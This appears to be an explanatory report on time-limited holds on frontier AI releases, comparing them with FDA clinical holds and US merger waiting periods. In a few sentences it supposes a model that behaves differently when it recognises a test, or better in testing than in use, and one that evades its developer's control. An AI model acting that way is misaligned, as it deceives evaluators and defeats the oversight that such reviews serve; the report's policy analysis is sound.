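# Time-limited holds on frontier AI model releases

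## What a time-limited hold on a model release is

A time-limited hold is an order that stops the release of one AI model for a fixed number of days. When the days run out, the developer may release the model unless someone with the authority to stop it takes further action. The order can come from a government agency or from a safety committee, a body inside or attached to the developer with formal authority over whether a model is released. The holds are meant for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The idea borrows from older time limits in US law: the 30 days that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to object to a first human trial of a new drug, the waiting periods before large mergers, and the deadlines for reviewing foreign investments.

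In a hypothetical case, a developer finishes a model and plans to launch it on 16 March. On 2 March it notifies its safety committee of the launch and sends the results of its safety tests. One test measures how much the model helps an amateur break into a protected computer network. On the first run, the model scored above the level at which the company's own rules call for extra safeguards. On the second, it scored well below that level, and the testing team can't explain the difference. On 9 March the committee puts a 30-day hold on the release, which gives the team until 8 April to find out which score to believe.

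### Four ways to stop a launch

The committee used a *hold*, which is an order, given for a reason, that stops one release for a limited time. A hold doesn't delay models that nobody has questions about. But somebody has to spot the problem before launch, so a hold needs a period of notice beforehand. The committee had two weeks between notice and launch. If it had first opened the test results on 17 March, the model would already have been public.

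A *waiting period* is a fixed delay that applies to every release a developer gives notice of, whether or not anyone objects. If the company's rules had set a 30-day waiting period, the model could not have been released before 1 April, even with clean results. This gives reviewers time to look for problems before they suspect any. The drawback is that harmless models are delayed as long as dangerous ones.

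A *veto* is a refusal with no end date. It stands until whoever issued it lifts it or someone else overrides it, so nothing would change on 8 April and the developer would have to go on arguing its case. A stop that somebody has to lift can still be short. US export-control restrictions halted access to two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026, and the government lifted them on 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Those eighteen days were fewer than the committee's 30. A hold and a veto differ in who has to act for the stop to end, and either can last longer than the other.

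A *licence* puts the burden on the developer, who may release nothing until the reviewer approves. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes regulating frontier AI much as the US regulates aircraft designs, calls this "approval regulation". A firm cannot legally market a product, and sometimes cannot even develop it, until a regulator explicitly approves it on the basis of experiments that demonstrate its safety. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketched a "release gate" of this kind, at which regulators could also require more tests, more safeguards or further training. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the MONITOR Act, a bill now before Congress, would require approval before any release of an advanced model.

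Suppose the committee stops meeting for good on 10 March. The developer may still launch the model on 1 April under the waiting period, or on 8 April under the hold, but may not launch it at all under a veto or a licence. Most of the argument over these designs is about what should happen when a reviewer doesn't act.

### What a frontier model is, and what releasing it involves

An AI model's weights are a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Once training ends, the weights are effectively stored in a single computer file. Lawmakers usually identify frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning, according to the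 text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

Computing power is a rough proxy for danger. Belfield thinks governments would do better to regulate by what a model can do, but he defends using computing power because developers can estimate it in advance, while they often learn a model's capabilities only after training or even after release. The EU sets its threshold lower and can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

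A developer can release a model by keeping the weights on its own machines and letting customers use it through an app or a programming interface. It can then watch how people use the model, change its safeguards and, if necessary, switch it off. A developer can also release a model by publishing the weights, and anyone who copies the file then has the model for good. A hold imposed a day after release still has some value if the developer has kept the weights, but almost none if it has published them.

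A release can also be partial. Anthropic gave its Mythos model only a restricted release in April 2026, after the model had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities. The drafters of a hold have to decide whether it covers a launch to a few dozen chosen customers. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, which on its face includes such a launch. The definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. If a hold used the same definition, outside testers could keep working during the hold, as they would need to.

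The definition also leaves out use by the developer's own staff, so a company could comply with a hold while hundreds of its engineers used the model every day. That matters for dangers that do not depend on customers, such as a model that evades its developer's control. California deals with internal use separately by having large developers (those with yearly revenue above $500 million) send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks they have assessed.

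Near the end of this process, a safety committee compares the results of tests for dangerous capabilities with the company's own thresholds and judges whether the safeguards are good enough for the model. It then approves the release, blocks it, or asks for more work. Some companies' committees may only advise, but a hold requires a committee whose decision binds the people running the launch.

### Two aims that pull against each other

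A time-limited hold delays a model's release so that reviewers can examine a danger before the public is exposed to it. The time limit protects the developer from an indefinite delay, and each day added to give reviewers more time weakens that protection.

If a hold is too short, it ends before the work is done. *Certified Safe* recounts that the 1938 US drug law gave the FDA only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug, and that Congress raised the limit to 180 days after the thalidomide disaster. In the invented case, 30 days may be plenty. If the two scores differ because someone set up the second test wrongly, the team will know within a week. But if they differ because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the team could need months, and the hold will still end on 8 April.

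The case for an end date rests on the reviewer's incentives. A committee that approves a harmful model will be blamed for it, while few people will ever hear about a harmless model that it held back. Without a deadline, the committee therefore has good reason to keep extending the hold. A fixed date forces it to either find a problem or let the release proceed. It also lets the developer plan, which may matter more to the business than the length of the delay. Opponents can object that an end date rewards developers for stalling until the hold expires, though the strength of this objection depends on the details of the rule.

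### Seven choices

Any hold, whoever designs it, has to settle seven things. The rules of the company in the invented case might read like this:

| Choice | The company's rule |
|---|---|
| Who may impose the hold | The safety committee, by majority vote |
| On what grounds | A safety-test result that nobody has explained |
| What starts the clock | The committee's written order |
| How long it runs | 30 days |
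| How it can be extended | Once, by up to 30 days, if the board of directors agrees |
| Default at expiry | The developer may release the model |
| Who can act after expiry | The board, which may still refuse the release |

An internal committee sees the test results first, but its members work for or alongside the company that wants to release the model. An agency is independent of the company but knows only what the developer shows it. Some drafters would involve a court. The News International reports that under a bill Anthropic has circulated, only a federal judge could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request.

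A hold is most useful while a danger is still unproven, so its grounds have to allow for doubt. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A committee that had to show a risk of that size would have struggled to stop the March launch, because it did not yet know which score was right. But almost every model has some test result that puzzles someone, so the looser the grounds are, the more the developer depends on the other choices for protection.

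When the clock starts matters if a developer hands over only half its test results. If any notice starts the clock, the reviewer loses days waiting for the rest. Many review systems therefore start it only on a *complete notice*, the full set of documents and results that the rules require. This lets a reviewer gain time by declaring the file incomplete. The company in the invented case avoids that dispute by starting its clock with the committee's order, but the committee then uses part of its 30 days to collect what it should have had on 2 March.

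The *default at expiry* is what happens if a hold ends without a decision. Under most holds, the release may then go ahead. Lawyers call it *deemed approval* when a rule treats the reviewer's silence as permission. Even a mandatory review can have this default. One pending bill would require government review of powerful models but allow deployment if the reviewers miss their deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Under the opposite default, an unresolved 30-day hold continues to block the model after the 30 days are over, which has the effect of a veto.

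Extensions can produce the same result more slowly. A committee that can renew its own order every month without limit has a veto. The company's rule prevents this by allowing only one extension, which the board must approve. The rule would still fail if the committee could issue a new hold on 9 April over the same two test scores, so the rules also need to bar a second hold on the same finding.

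Someone must be able to block the release after the hold expires. Otherwise, if a committee confirms the danger on 7 April, the public is protected for only one more day. That power could belong to the board, an agency or a court, but whoever has it must learn of the committee's finding before the hold expires.

### Whether any law provides for such a hold

United States law does not appear to require developers to have a safety committee that can stop a release. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, neither creates such a committee nor gives an existing one that power. It requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model. The developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model before or at release, so there is no mandatory waiting period. *Trust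 but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the state trusts companies, which have most of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management, and gives public bodies the means to check the companies' claims.

SB 53 could still give legal force to a company's own hold, because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. If that framework allowed the safety committee to stop a release for 30 days, the developer would break the law, on a plain reading of the statute, by launching on day ten of a hold. But the company could delete the rule. It would have 30 days to publish the changed framework and its reasons, and might release the model before then.

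Other states have taken a similar approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as focusing on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reports that New York's law does not take effect until January 2027 and that the independent audits in Illinois begin in 2028. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and found that all nine share four duties: keeping a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them. Giving a committee the power to stop a release is not among them. Federal bills would let the government suspend dangerous systems, but none had become law by November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,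 2026) found members of Congress still reworking their drafts.

The nearest thing to an official safety committee comes from a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. According to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to run those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the team and evaluate the auditor's reports. None of the commitments it lists lets the committee delay a launch. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a client note from the law firm Arnold & Porter, adds that such voluntary commitments can over time shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that never signed. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*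 (2026) reports that the committees are due to meet by 31 January 2027 and that their first task is to judge whether the companies are keeping to the accord.

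## The FDA's 30-day review and the clinical hold

Anyone who wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA. The company or researcher who files it, called the sponsor, must wait 30 days and may begin the trial if the FDA has not objected by then. A 30-day hold on an AI release takes its length from this rule. But if the FDA objects, it issues a clinical hold, which has no end date.

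### From filing to the first dose

An investigational new drug application (IND) contains animal test results, a description of how the sponsor makes the drug, a trial plan, and an investigator brochure that summarizes what the sponsor knows about the drug for the doctors running the trial. Under section 312.40 of the federal drug regulations, the IND takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency orders a hold or clears the trial earlier. The FDA confirms the date of receipt to the sponsor in writing. Doctors may not give the drug to participants until the IND is in effect.

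The 30-day review is a waiting period that every new IND goes through. A clinical hold lasts until the FDA lifts it, so it is effectively a veto.

FDA reviewers can contact the sponsor with questions or advice at any time, but these bind the sponsor only if they come with a hold order. If reviewers find a problem that could justify a hold, they must first try to resolve it with the sponsor, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. If that fails, the head of the responsible division can impose the hold by telephone. The order names the trials it covers and briefly explains the reasons for the hold. The FDA must send a written explanation within 30 days of the order, so a sponsor whose trial is stopped on day 30 of the review may not see the full reasons until day 60.

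Some trials test emergency treatments on patients who are too ill to consent. According to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, such a trial needs the FDA's written authorization in advance, and the agency has 30 days to answer. If the FDA misses that deadline, the trial still can't start.

### What justifies a hold

Phase 1 trials are the first in which people take the drug, and they mainly test for harmful effects. Under section 312.42, the FDA may stop one if participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, the doctors lack the right training, or the investigator brochure is misleading or materially incomplete. It may also stop a trial of a drug for a life-threatening disease if the sponsor excludes men or women who could have children only because the drug might harm their fertility or their offspring.

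The remaining ground for stopping a Phase 1 trial, and the most useful one for AI, is that the file does not contain enough of the required information to assess the risks. The FDA may impose a hold on this ground without showing that the drug is dangerous. A safety committee with two conflicting test scores and no explanation for the difference is in much the same position as the FDA with such a file.

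Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials give the drug to growing numbers of patients to find out whether it works as well as whether it is safe. All the Phase 1 grounds for a hold still apply, and the FDA may also stop a trial whose design is clearly inadequate to meet its stated aims, since it would expose patients to risk without producing useful evidence. The FDA can also stop a study that lacks a rigorous design if it is drawing patients away from a better trial, or if another available drug has shown a better balance of benefit and risk.

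A full hold stops every trial under an investigational new drug application, while a partial hold stops only some trials, or part of one, as Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) explains. If the FDA places a hold on a trial that is already running, doctors may not enrol anyone new. Patients already taking the drug should normally stop, though the FDA can let them continue for their own safety.

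The agency can also relax a hold in stages. In July 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, it stopped a Phase 1 trial of the Ebola drug TKM-Ebola after healthy volunteers who took it showed raised levels of cytokines, which are immune signaling proteins. In August the FDA changed the full hold to a partial one, which made it possible for doctors to give the drug to infected patients, according to *Humanitarian Access to Unapproved Interventions in Public Health Emergencies of International Concern*. A safety committee could similarly let a few security firms use a new model to repair software while the public launch remains on hold.

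### After a hold, the default changes

To get a hold lifted, the sponsor asks for its removal in writing and sends a complete response that addresses every issue in the FDA's order. The agency then has 30 calendar days to either remove the hold or keep it, and must give reasons for its decision. Even if the agency misses the deadline, the regulation explicitly bars the sponsor from proceeding with the trial until the FDA has told it that the hold is over.

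Congress made the 30-day reply a legal requirement in the 1990s. The FDA added the requirement to its regulations in 1998 and, in the same rule, clarified when a sponsor may resume a trial. A sponsor who disagrees with a hold can ask the FDA to reconsider it, or go to court.

The 30 days also start only with a complete response, and FDA reviewers decide whether it is complete. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018) reported that the agency had revised its internal manual to set a time by which it should tell sponsors that a response is incomplete. Without that notice, a sponsor could wait for weeks, unaware that the 30 days had not started.

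Time eventually works against the sponsor. If a hold covers every trial under an IND for a year, the FDA may declare the IND inactive, after giving the sponsor 30 days to object. Five years of inactivity are a ground for terminating it altogether. The effect of silence therefore depends on the stage the application has reached:

| Stage | Time limit | If the deadline passes in silence |
|---|---|---|
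| Sponsor files an ordinary IND | FDA has 30 days to object | The trial may begin |
| Sponsor files an IND for a trial without patients' consent | FDA has 30 days to decide | The trial may not begin |
| FDA orders a hold | None on the hold itself | The trial stays stopped |
| Sponsor sends a complete response | FDA has 30 days to reply | The trial stays stopped |
| FDA proposes to terminate the IND | Sponsor has 30 days to reply | The FDA terminates the IND |

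In the invented case, the hold by the AI company's committee ends on 8 April even if nobody has explained the two test scores by then. Under a rule copied from section 312.42, the testing team would have to send the committee an explanation. The committee would have 30 days to answer, and the launch would wait until the committee was satisfied.

A hold that permits release when it expires therefore copies only the first half of the FDA model. The FDA treats silence as permission when its reviewers have found nothing serious enough to stop, whereas the company does so even after its reviewers have found a problem. There may be good reasons for that choice, such as distrust of a committee that could otherwise block a release for years, but the FDA's practice is not a precedent for it. Following the FDA model would mean giving reviewers a fixed period to review every release, then an open-ended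 power to stop any that didn't satisfy them.

### How often trials are stopped, and for how long

Most sponsors never face a clinical hold. In fiscal year 2013 the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 initial INDs and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within the first 30 days. A retrospective review of all 1,410 files found that the most common reason for a hold was a problem with the drug's manufacture and quality, followed by problems with the trial plan and then by animal toxicology results. More than half of the INDs put on hold became active within a year. Companies and academic researchers fared about equally well, as did drugs for rare and common diseases.

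Those figures are more than a decade old and cover only holds at the first review. They also can't be used to estimate how many injuries the holds prevented, because nobody ran the stopped trials as first planned. Still, the rate does not seem unique to that year. FDA staff studied 956 cancer drugs with INDs from 2014 to 2017 and found that the agency had put 75 on hold, just under 8%, according to a summary reposted on a blog, Awesome Capital's *Is FDA Pressing Pause on More Cancer* (2024). Two thirds of those holds came before a Phase 1 trial had begun, usually over safety, the starting dose, the plan for raising the dose, or the choice of patients.

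The hold rate has changed much more at the FDA's separate centre for biological products, which reviews gene and cell therapies. The centre put 26% of INDs on hold in fiscal year 2021, 22% in 2022, 13% in 2023 and 8.4% in the first three quarters of 2024, according to a talk by Christopher Joneckis, an official there, reported in RAPS's *Convergence* (2024). He credited earlier meetings with sponsors, new internal procedures for imposing holds, and better training for reviewers. Sponsors probably learned what the reviewers wanted to see, and reviewers learned to settle more problems without a formal order, since new biological products are unlikely to have become three times safer in three years.

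A new body reviewing AI models might well start near the top of that range. Peter Marks, who then ran the biologics centre, blamed its many gene-therapy holds partly on inexperienced sponsors, files that lacked key information, and his own staff's workload. The first AI reviewers could face all of these problems. The drug centre, by contrast, has had decades of practice and a steady supply of cases. FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts* counts 1,960 INDs received in 2025. At the 2013 rate, about 175 of those would have been put on hold in the first 30 days.

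The total number of holds has also grown. The drug centre imposed 380 in fiscal year 2022 (259 full and 121 partial), up from 198 in 2012. These totals can include holds on trials already under way, so dividing them by the number of new INDs would overstate a sponsor's chance of being stopped at the start. The Wall Street Journal, using records it requested from the FDA, counted 747 holds in 2022. It also found that holds rose by 66% between 2014 and 2021 while applications rose by 43%, which suggests that growth in research explains only part of the increase.

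The length of holds is harder to establish, because the public mostly learns of them from the sponsors, and companies that choose to publicise their holds are not a random sample. Among the cases the Pink Sheet collected, a hold on a Sarepta gene therapy lasted two months, one on Gilead's cancer drug magrolimab about three, one on an Astellas gene therapy about seven, and one on a bluebird bio treatment for sickle cell disease a year. A hold that expired after 30 days would have ended in all four cases before the FDA was satisfied.

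The short first deadline may cause some holds. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, complained that the agency's questions tend to arrive on day 29, and that after several rounds some trials never restart. He described a suspicion that reviewers ask late questions to buy time. This is a private-practice lawyer's impression, without figures, but the rules make it plausible. A reviewer who is still unsure on the last day can't ask for ten more days and must either let the trial start or stop it indefinitely. The company Regenxbio took a dispute over a hold to court in November 2019, claiming that the FDA had stopped its trials without warning or a reasoned explanation. The agency lifted the hold in January 2020, before the courts had decided whether the company was right.

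### One hold from start to finish

GH001 is an inhaled form of mebufotenin, a psychedelic drug, intended for people whose depression has not responded to other treatment. In 2023 its Irish developer, GH Research, filed an IND to test the drug in healthy volunteers with its own new inhaler. That September, the company announced that the FDA had put the IND on hold at the end of the 30-day review (GH Research, 2023). The agency said it had insufficient information to assess the risks to participants and promised a letter with details within another 30 days.

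The FDA made three demands in its letter, which GH Research listed with its third-quarter results. An earlier study had found changes in the airways of rats that inhaled the drug, so the FDA wanted another study in rats and one in a non-rodent species. It also wanted more evidence that the inhaler's design worked as intended, and an updated investigator brochure. The animal studies would take longer than the brochure, and the company could not speed them up. In January 2025 it announced that they were complete, according to OINDPnews' *GH Research says it has completed studies related to IND hold* (2025), and said that the results supported its view that the airway changes occurred only in rats.

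In June 2025 the company sent the FDA its complete response (OINDPnews, *GH Research submits response to clinical hold of IND for GH001*, 2025). By 23 July the FDA had replied that it had no more questions about the inhaler or the second animal species, dogs, but it kept the hold because of its concerns about the rats' airways. According to GH Research (2025), the agency asked for either more data or a better justification. The company responded again, and on 5 January 2026 it announced that the FDA had lifted the hold (GH Research, 2026). Within a few months the company had enrolled all the volunteers for its first trial in the United States.

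The hold had lasted at least two years and three months. The FDA spent little of that time on its replies. About a year and a half passed between the agency's letter and the company's response, while the company ran its studies and prepared its documents. Under a hold that expired after 30 days, the company could have given volunteers the drug in October 2023, before it had any results from dogs. At that point neither side had the evidence to settle whether the company's explanation was right. It may have been right all along, in which case giving volunteers the drug then may have done no harm, but the company did not say what finally persuaded the FDA.

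The hold applied only in the United States. The company was already testing GH001 on patients in Europe, and reported in February 2025 that this trial had met its main goal. According to GH Research (2026), it also moved the study for which it had filed the IND to the UK and completed enrolment there by the spring of 2026. This geographic limit would matter more for an American hold on an AI model, because an American patient can't take part in a British drug trial from home, but people in America could use a model published in Britain the same day.

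### Whether the comparison with AI works

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines which features of the drug industry make the FDA's system possible and whether frontier AI shares them. Its definition of approval regulation includes permission to begin an earlier stage of development as well as permission to sell a product, so it covers both the clinical hold and the final decision on a drug.

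One of their objections is that an AI product is hard to define. Patients receive the same molecule that a drug company tested, but a developer or customer can change an AI model after testing by training it further or connecting it to software that lets it do more. If every such change needed a new 30-day review, routine updates would be delayed. If few did, people might use a model quite different from the one reviewers examined. Evidence is also harder to accumulate. Doctors can pool the experience of thousands of patients who took one drug, but an accident with one modified model may reveal little about another.

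A clinical hold applies to particular trials under an investigational new drug application (IND). A hold on a model could similarly cover one version, with a given set of safeguards, for a given group of users. Any release outside those limits would need a new notice. The hold would not control people who download published weights and alter them.

Carpenter and Ezell give more weight to the problem that nobody understands the harms of AI well enough. Drug reviewers know that many medicines damage the liver, and they have established ways to measure the damage and estimate how likely it is. AI reviewers may face dangers that no one has imagined. Developers use red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but the testers mostly try what they can think of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe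 enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than in use.

This objection is stronger against final drug approval than against the clinical hold. The FDA usually has results from large trials when it decides whether a company may sell a drug. Before the first human trial, it works from animal studies, manufacturing details and a plan for limiting the danger, and decides whether it knows enough to let a small number of people take the drug. A committee reviewing a model before launch has roughly that kind of evidence: tests in artificial settings, a description of the safeguards, and a plan for who gets access.

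That reply has two limits. First, the FDA can reject a file for insufficient information because its regulations list what a sponsor must supply. Frontier AI has no such agreed list, so a cautious committee could find almost any file insufficient. Second, an AI launch can reach millions of people at once, and many of those it might harm will never have agreed to take part. A Phase 1 trial usually involves a small group of volunteers, with doctors watching them. If reviewers let a bad trial through, the FDA can still stop it, and the drug must pass further trials and a final decision before it goes on sale. The clinical hold is therefore a better model for the first limited release to chosen testers than for the public launch that follows.

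Carpenter and Ezell's remaining objections are that AI risks can spread and that the rules would be hard to enforce. A failed drug that stays unsold endangers hardly anyone, but a model can be dangerous before its release because a thief who copies the weights can use them anywhere. A hold on the launch would not prevent this. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules. Carpenter and Ezell are somewhat hopeful about enforcement, because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the operators of large data centres could notice it, and the expense may keep the number of developers small. Cheaper training methods would weaken both advantages. In drug regulation, at least, countries did not compete to loosen their rules as feared, and Europe moved towards the stricter American standards.

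They also report that five years after a group of drugs won approval in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. GH Research, by contrast, could not start its American trial until it satisfied the FDA, and it completed the animal studies the agency had asked for. The two kinds of study differ in cost and difficulty, but a developer has an obvious reason to finish a test when the launch depends on the result. That reason is much weaker if the hold expires on a fixed date.

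Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. The FDA's powers took most of a century to develop. In 1906 Congress let the government act against bad drugs only after they were on the market. It added review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as scientists improved drug testing methods. AI regulators could also learn gradually, starting with reporting rules and shared tests. A few early holds with written reasons might help build the missing list of required information. The weakness of this approach, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, is that regulators might learn too late, because the worst accidents could be hard to recover from.

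## Waiting periods for mergers and foreign investments

Companies that plan a large merger in the United States must wait 30 days, like the sponsor of a new drug, and may go ahead if the reviewers do nothing. Reviewers who object can extend the wait by demanding more documents, but after that they must persuade a judge to stop the deal, whereas the FDA can impose an open-ended hold. Foreign investments go through a longer series of deadlines, the last of which is the President's. In both systems, difficult cases often take much longer than the deadlines, partly because the companies agree to extra time.

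### Notice and the first 30 days

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice before they complete a merger or acquisition above a certain size. The two agencies look for deals that may substantially reduce competition. The size threshold changes every year, and in February 2025 it rose to $126.4 million.

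Before 1976, according to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, companies often completed questionable mergers before the antitrust agencies had time to examine them. The agencies then had to sue, and even when they could prove that a merger was illegal, legal principles often kept courts from undoing it. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act moved the review to before the merger closed, when the government could still stop it. Publishing a model's weights is even harder to undo than a merger.

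Section 18a of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* sets out the rules on waiting. The waiting period begins when both agencies have received the forms from both the buyer and the seller. It ends on the thirtieth day after that, or on the next working day if the thirtieth is a weekend or public holiday. The companies may not complete the deal before then, and a company that does risks a penalty of up to $53,088 a day.

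A company that can't finish the form may submit what it has and explain why it can't finish, and the waiting period still starts. If the agencies think the filing falls substantially short, they can ask a federal court to extend the waiting period until the company complies.

The wait is only 15 days for a cash tender offer, in which a buyer offers cash directly to a company's shareholders. The buyer's filing alone starts this period, and a court may not extend it on the grounds that the target company was slow to send its own documents. Otherwise, managers who opposed a takeover could delay it by filing late. Any AI rule that let a competitor or a reluctant reviewer decide when the waiting period starts would create the same risk.

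The agencies may also end the wait early if neither intends to act, in which case they publish a notice. In fiscal year 2016 they granted 1,102 of 1,374 requests for early termination, and the granted requests made up about 60% of all deals reported that year. They suspended the practice in 2021 and granted only five requests in fiscal year 2022, none in 2023 and three in 2024. For several years, then, almost every deal waited the full 30 days, although Congress had not changed the law. The agencies restored early termination in March 2025, but Dechert's *DAMITT Q1 2026*, one of the law firm's regular counts of merger investigations, notes that they use it far less than before. In fiscal year 2025 they granted 265 of 911 requests. Designers of a waiting period with an early exit should expect reviewers to suspend early exits at times, perhaps because they are short of staff or distrust the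 industry.

### The second request

If a deal worries the agencies, they decide which of them will investigate. Within the 30 days, that agency can send the companies a *second request*, a demand for further documents and information. The companies then may not complete the deal until 30 days after both have substantially complied. In a cash tender offer, the wait is 10 days after the buyer complies. A company that considers the request excessive, or believes it has already complied, can petition a senior agency official who has no direct responsibility for the case.

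The agency's further 30 days begin only once it has the material. In the invented case, by contrast, the hold's 30 days run while the testing team is still looking for an explanation of the two scores, so a slow answer leaves the committee less time to study it. Under merger rules, the first wait would have lasted from the notice on 2 March until 1 April. If the committee had demanded an explanation on 31 March and the team had sent one on 20 April, the second wait would have ended on 20 May. The slow answer would have delayed the developer, but the committee would still have had 30 days to study it.

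This arrangement depends on companies telling the truth when they certify that they have handed everything over. In November 2024 the Antitrust Division accused Amedisys, a home health company, of falsely certifying that it had answered the division's document requests truthfully and completely. Amedisys agreed to a $1.1 million penalty. In a larger case, the division alleges that the investment firm KKR altered documents in its merger filings, withheld others, and sometimes did not file at all. That case, which carries a maximum penalty of more than $650 million, was still before the courts when the FTC published its report. Safety-test results would need similar protection, since the developer runs many of the tests and could leave out unfavorable results.

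The waiting period also bars a buyer from taking control of the target's business early, which lawyers call "gun jumping". Three oil companies, XCL, Verdun and EP Energy, agreed to pay $5.6 million after the FTC alleged that EP had let the other two take over important parts of its daily business before the waiting period ended. A developer could similarly get around a hold by giving large customers early access and calling it a trial, so the drafters of a hold would have to specify which steps towards a launch it forbids.

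Only a federal district court can extend the wait beyond the further 30 days, and only a court can block the deal. The agency has to bring a case and ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that keeps the companies from merging while the case continues. If the agency does nothing, they may merge.

The companies may merge once the wait ends, but their merger can still be illegal. Under the U.S. Code, nothing the agencies do or fail to do during the review bars them from suing later. State governments can also sue. According to Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026), a coalition of state attorneys general sued to block Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, which the Justice Department had already cleared after eight months.

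### Few investigations, but long ones

In fiscal year 2025 the agencies sent second requests in 41 of the 1,944 deals in which they had the power to do so, or 2.1%. Over the ten years from 2016 the share stayed between 1.6% and 3%. The FTC's figures also show that the agencies had first opened an initial investigation into 189 deals, or 9.7%, and that more than three quarters of those did not receive a second request. Second requests were more common among the largest deals. The agencies sent them in four of the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion, and in none of the 61 worth between $100 million and $150 million.

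For the great majority of companies, the law imposes a short and predictable delay, but the rest wait much longer. According to Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review* (2026), what the firm calls significant investigations took an average of 12.3 months in 2025, measured from the announcement of the deal to the end of the investigation. That was the longest average since the firm's figures began in 2011. One investigation, of Safran's deal with RTX, another aerospace company, lasted more than 23 months. The average fell to 9.9 months in the first half of 2026, though only nine investigations ended in that period.

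A second law firm, Akin, also counts investigations that the agencies dropped without a public statement. Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026) found that investigations averaged 9.1 months in the first half of 2026. Those that ended with an agency press release averaged 9.9 months, and those that ended without one averaged 8.2. Counts based on the agencies' announcements therefore somewhat overstate how long second requests take. Akin's figures are also incomplete, because companies do not always disclose that they have received a second request.

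Even nine months is more than four times the 60 days that the statute gives the agencies in an ordinary case. Some of the difference arises because the firms count from the announcement of a deal, and companies can take weeks or months after that to file. The companies also need time to collect the documents, and the statute doesn't limit how long they take. The rest is extra time that the companies grant the agency.

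Long reviews also have drawbacks. ACT's *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026), from an industry association, argues that AI companies depend on quick access to data, skilled people and computing power, and that a review lasting months or years can prevent an innovation altogether. It notes that significant investigations used to take 8.1 months on average. This argument has some force for companies that receive a second request, or that drop a plan because they fear one. It is much weaker against the 30-day wait, which is the only delay for about 98% of eligible deals.

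### How companies and agencies stretch the clock

In a *timing agreement*, the companies promise the agency not to complete their deal until some time after the 30-day statutory waiting period ends. The law does not require them to sign one, but an agency that runs out of time can sue, and most companies would prefer a few more weeks of discussion to a lawsuit. Companies that hope for clearance or a settlement also have little to gain by cutting the review short.

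The Justice Department has published a new template agreement that uses this bargain to shorten reviews. A company first sends the documents most likely to settle the case. About five weeks later, the department decides whether to close the investigation, narrow it or continue it in full, according to Dechert. Akin is unsure how much work this will save, because the department can still demand everything else and many companies will probably keep preparing a full response. Still, the approach would suit an AI model review in which one unexplained test result is the only obstacle, because the developer could address that result before completing the whole file.

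Companies can also extend the first 30 days by *refiling*. The buyer withdraws its notice shortly before the wait ends and files it again, which starts a new 30-day wait. This makes sense when the reviewers are nearly convinced that the deal is harmless but would otherwise send a second request before the deadline. The buyer accepts another month of waiting in the hope of avoiding the nine months that a second request would add. FDA reviewers who are still unsure on day 29 cannot get extra time this way.

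It is hard to say how voluntary these extensions are, because a company that refuses one risks a second request or a lawsuit. But the company can refuse, and an agency with only a weak case must then either sue or let the deal go through, a choice it could avoid if it had the power to extend its own deadline.

### The dispute over the notification form

How much the agencies can learn in the first 30 days depends on what companies must disclose in the filing form. In February 2025 the FTC introduced a much longer form to replace one that was almost 50 years old and that the agencies considered inadequate for modern mergers. Companies had to provide more information about the deal, the structure of the businesses involved and the markets in which they compete, so that staff could spot problems within those 30 days.

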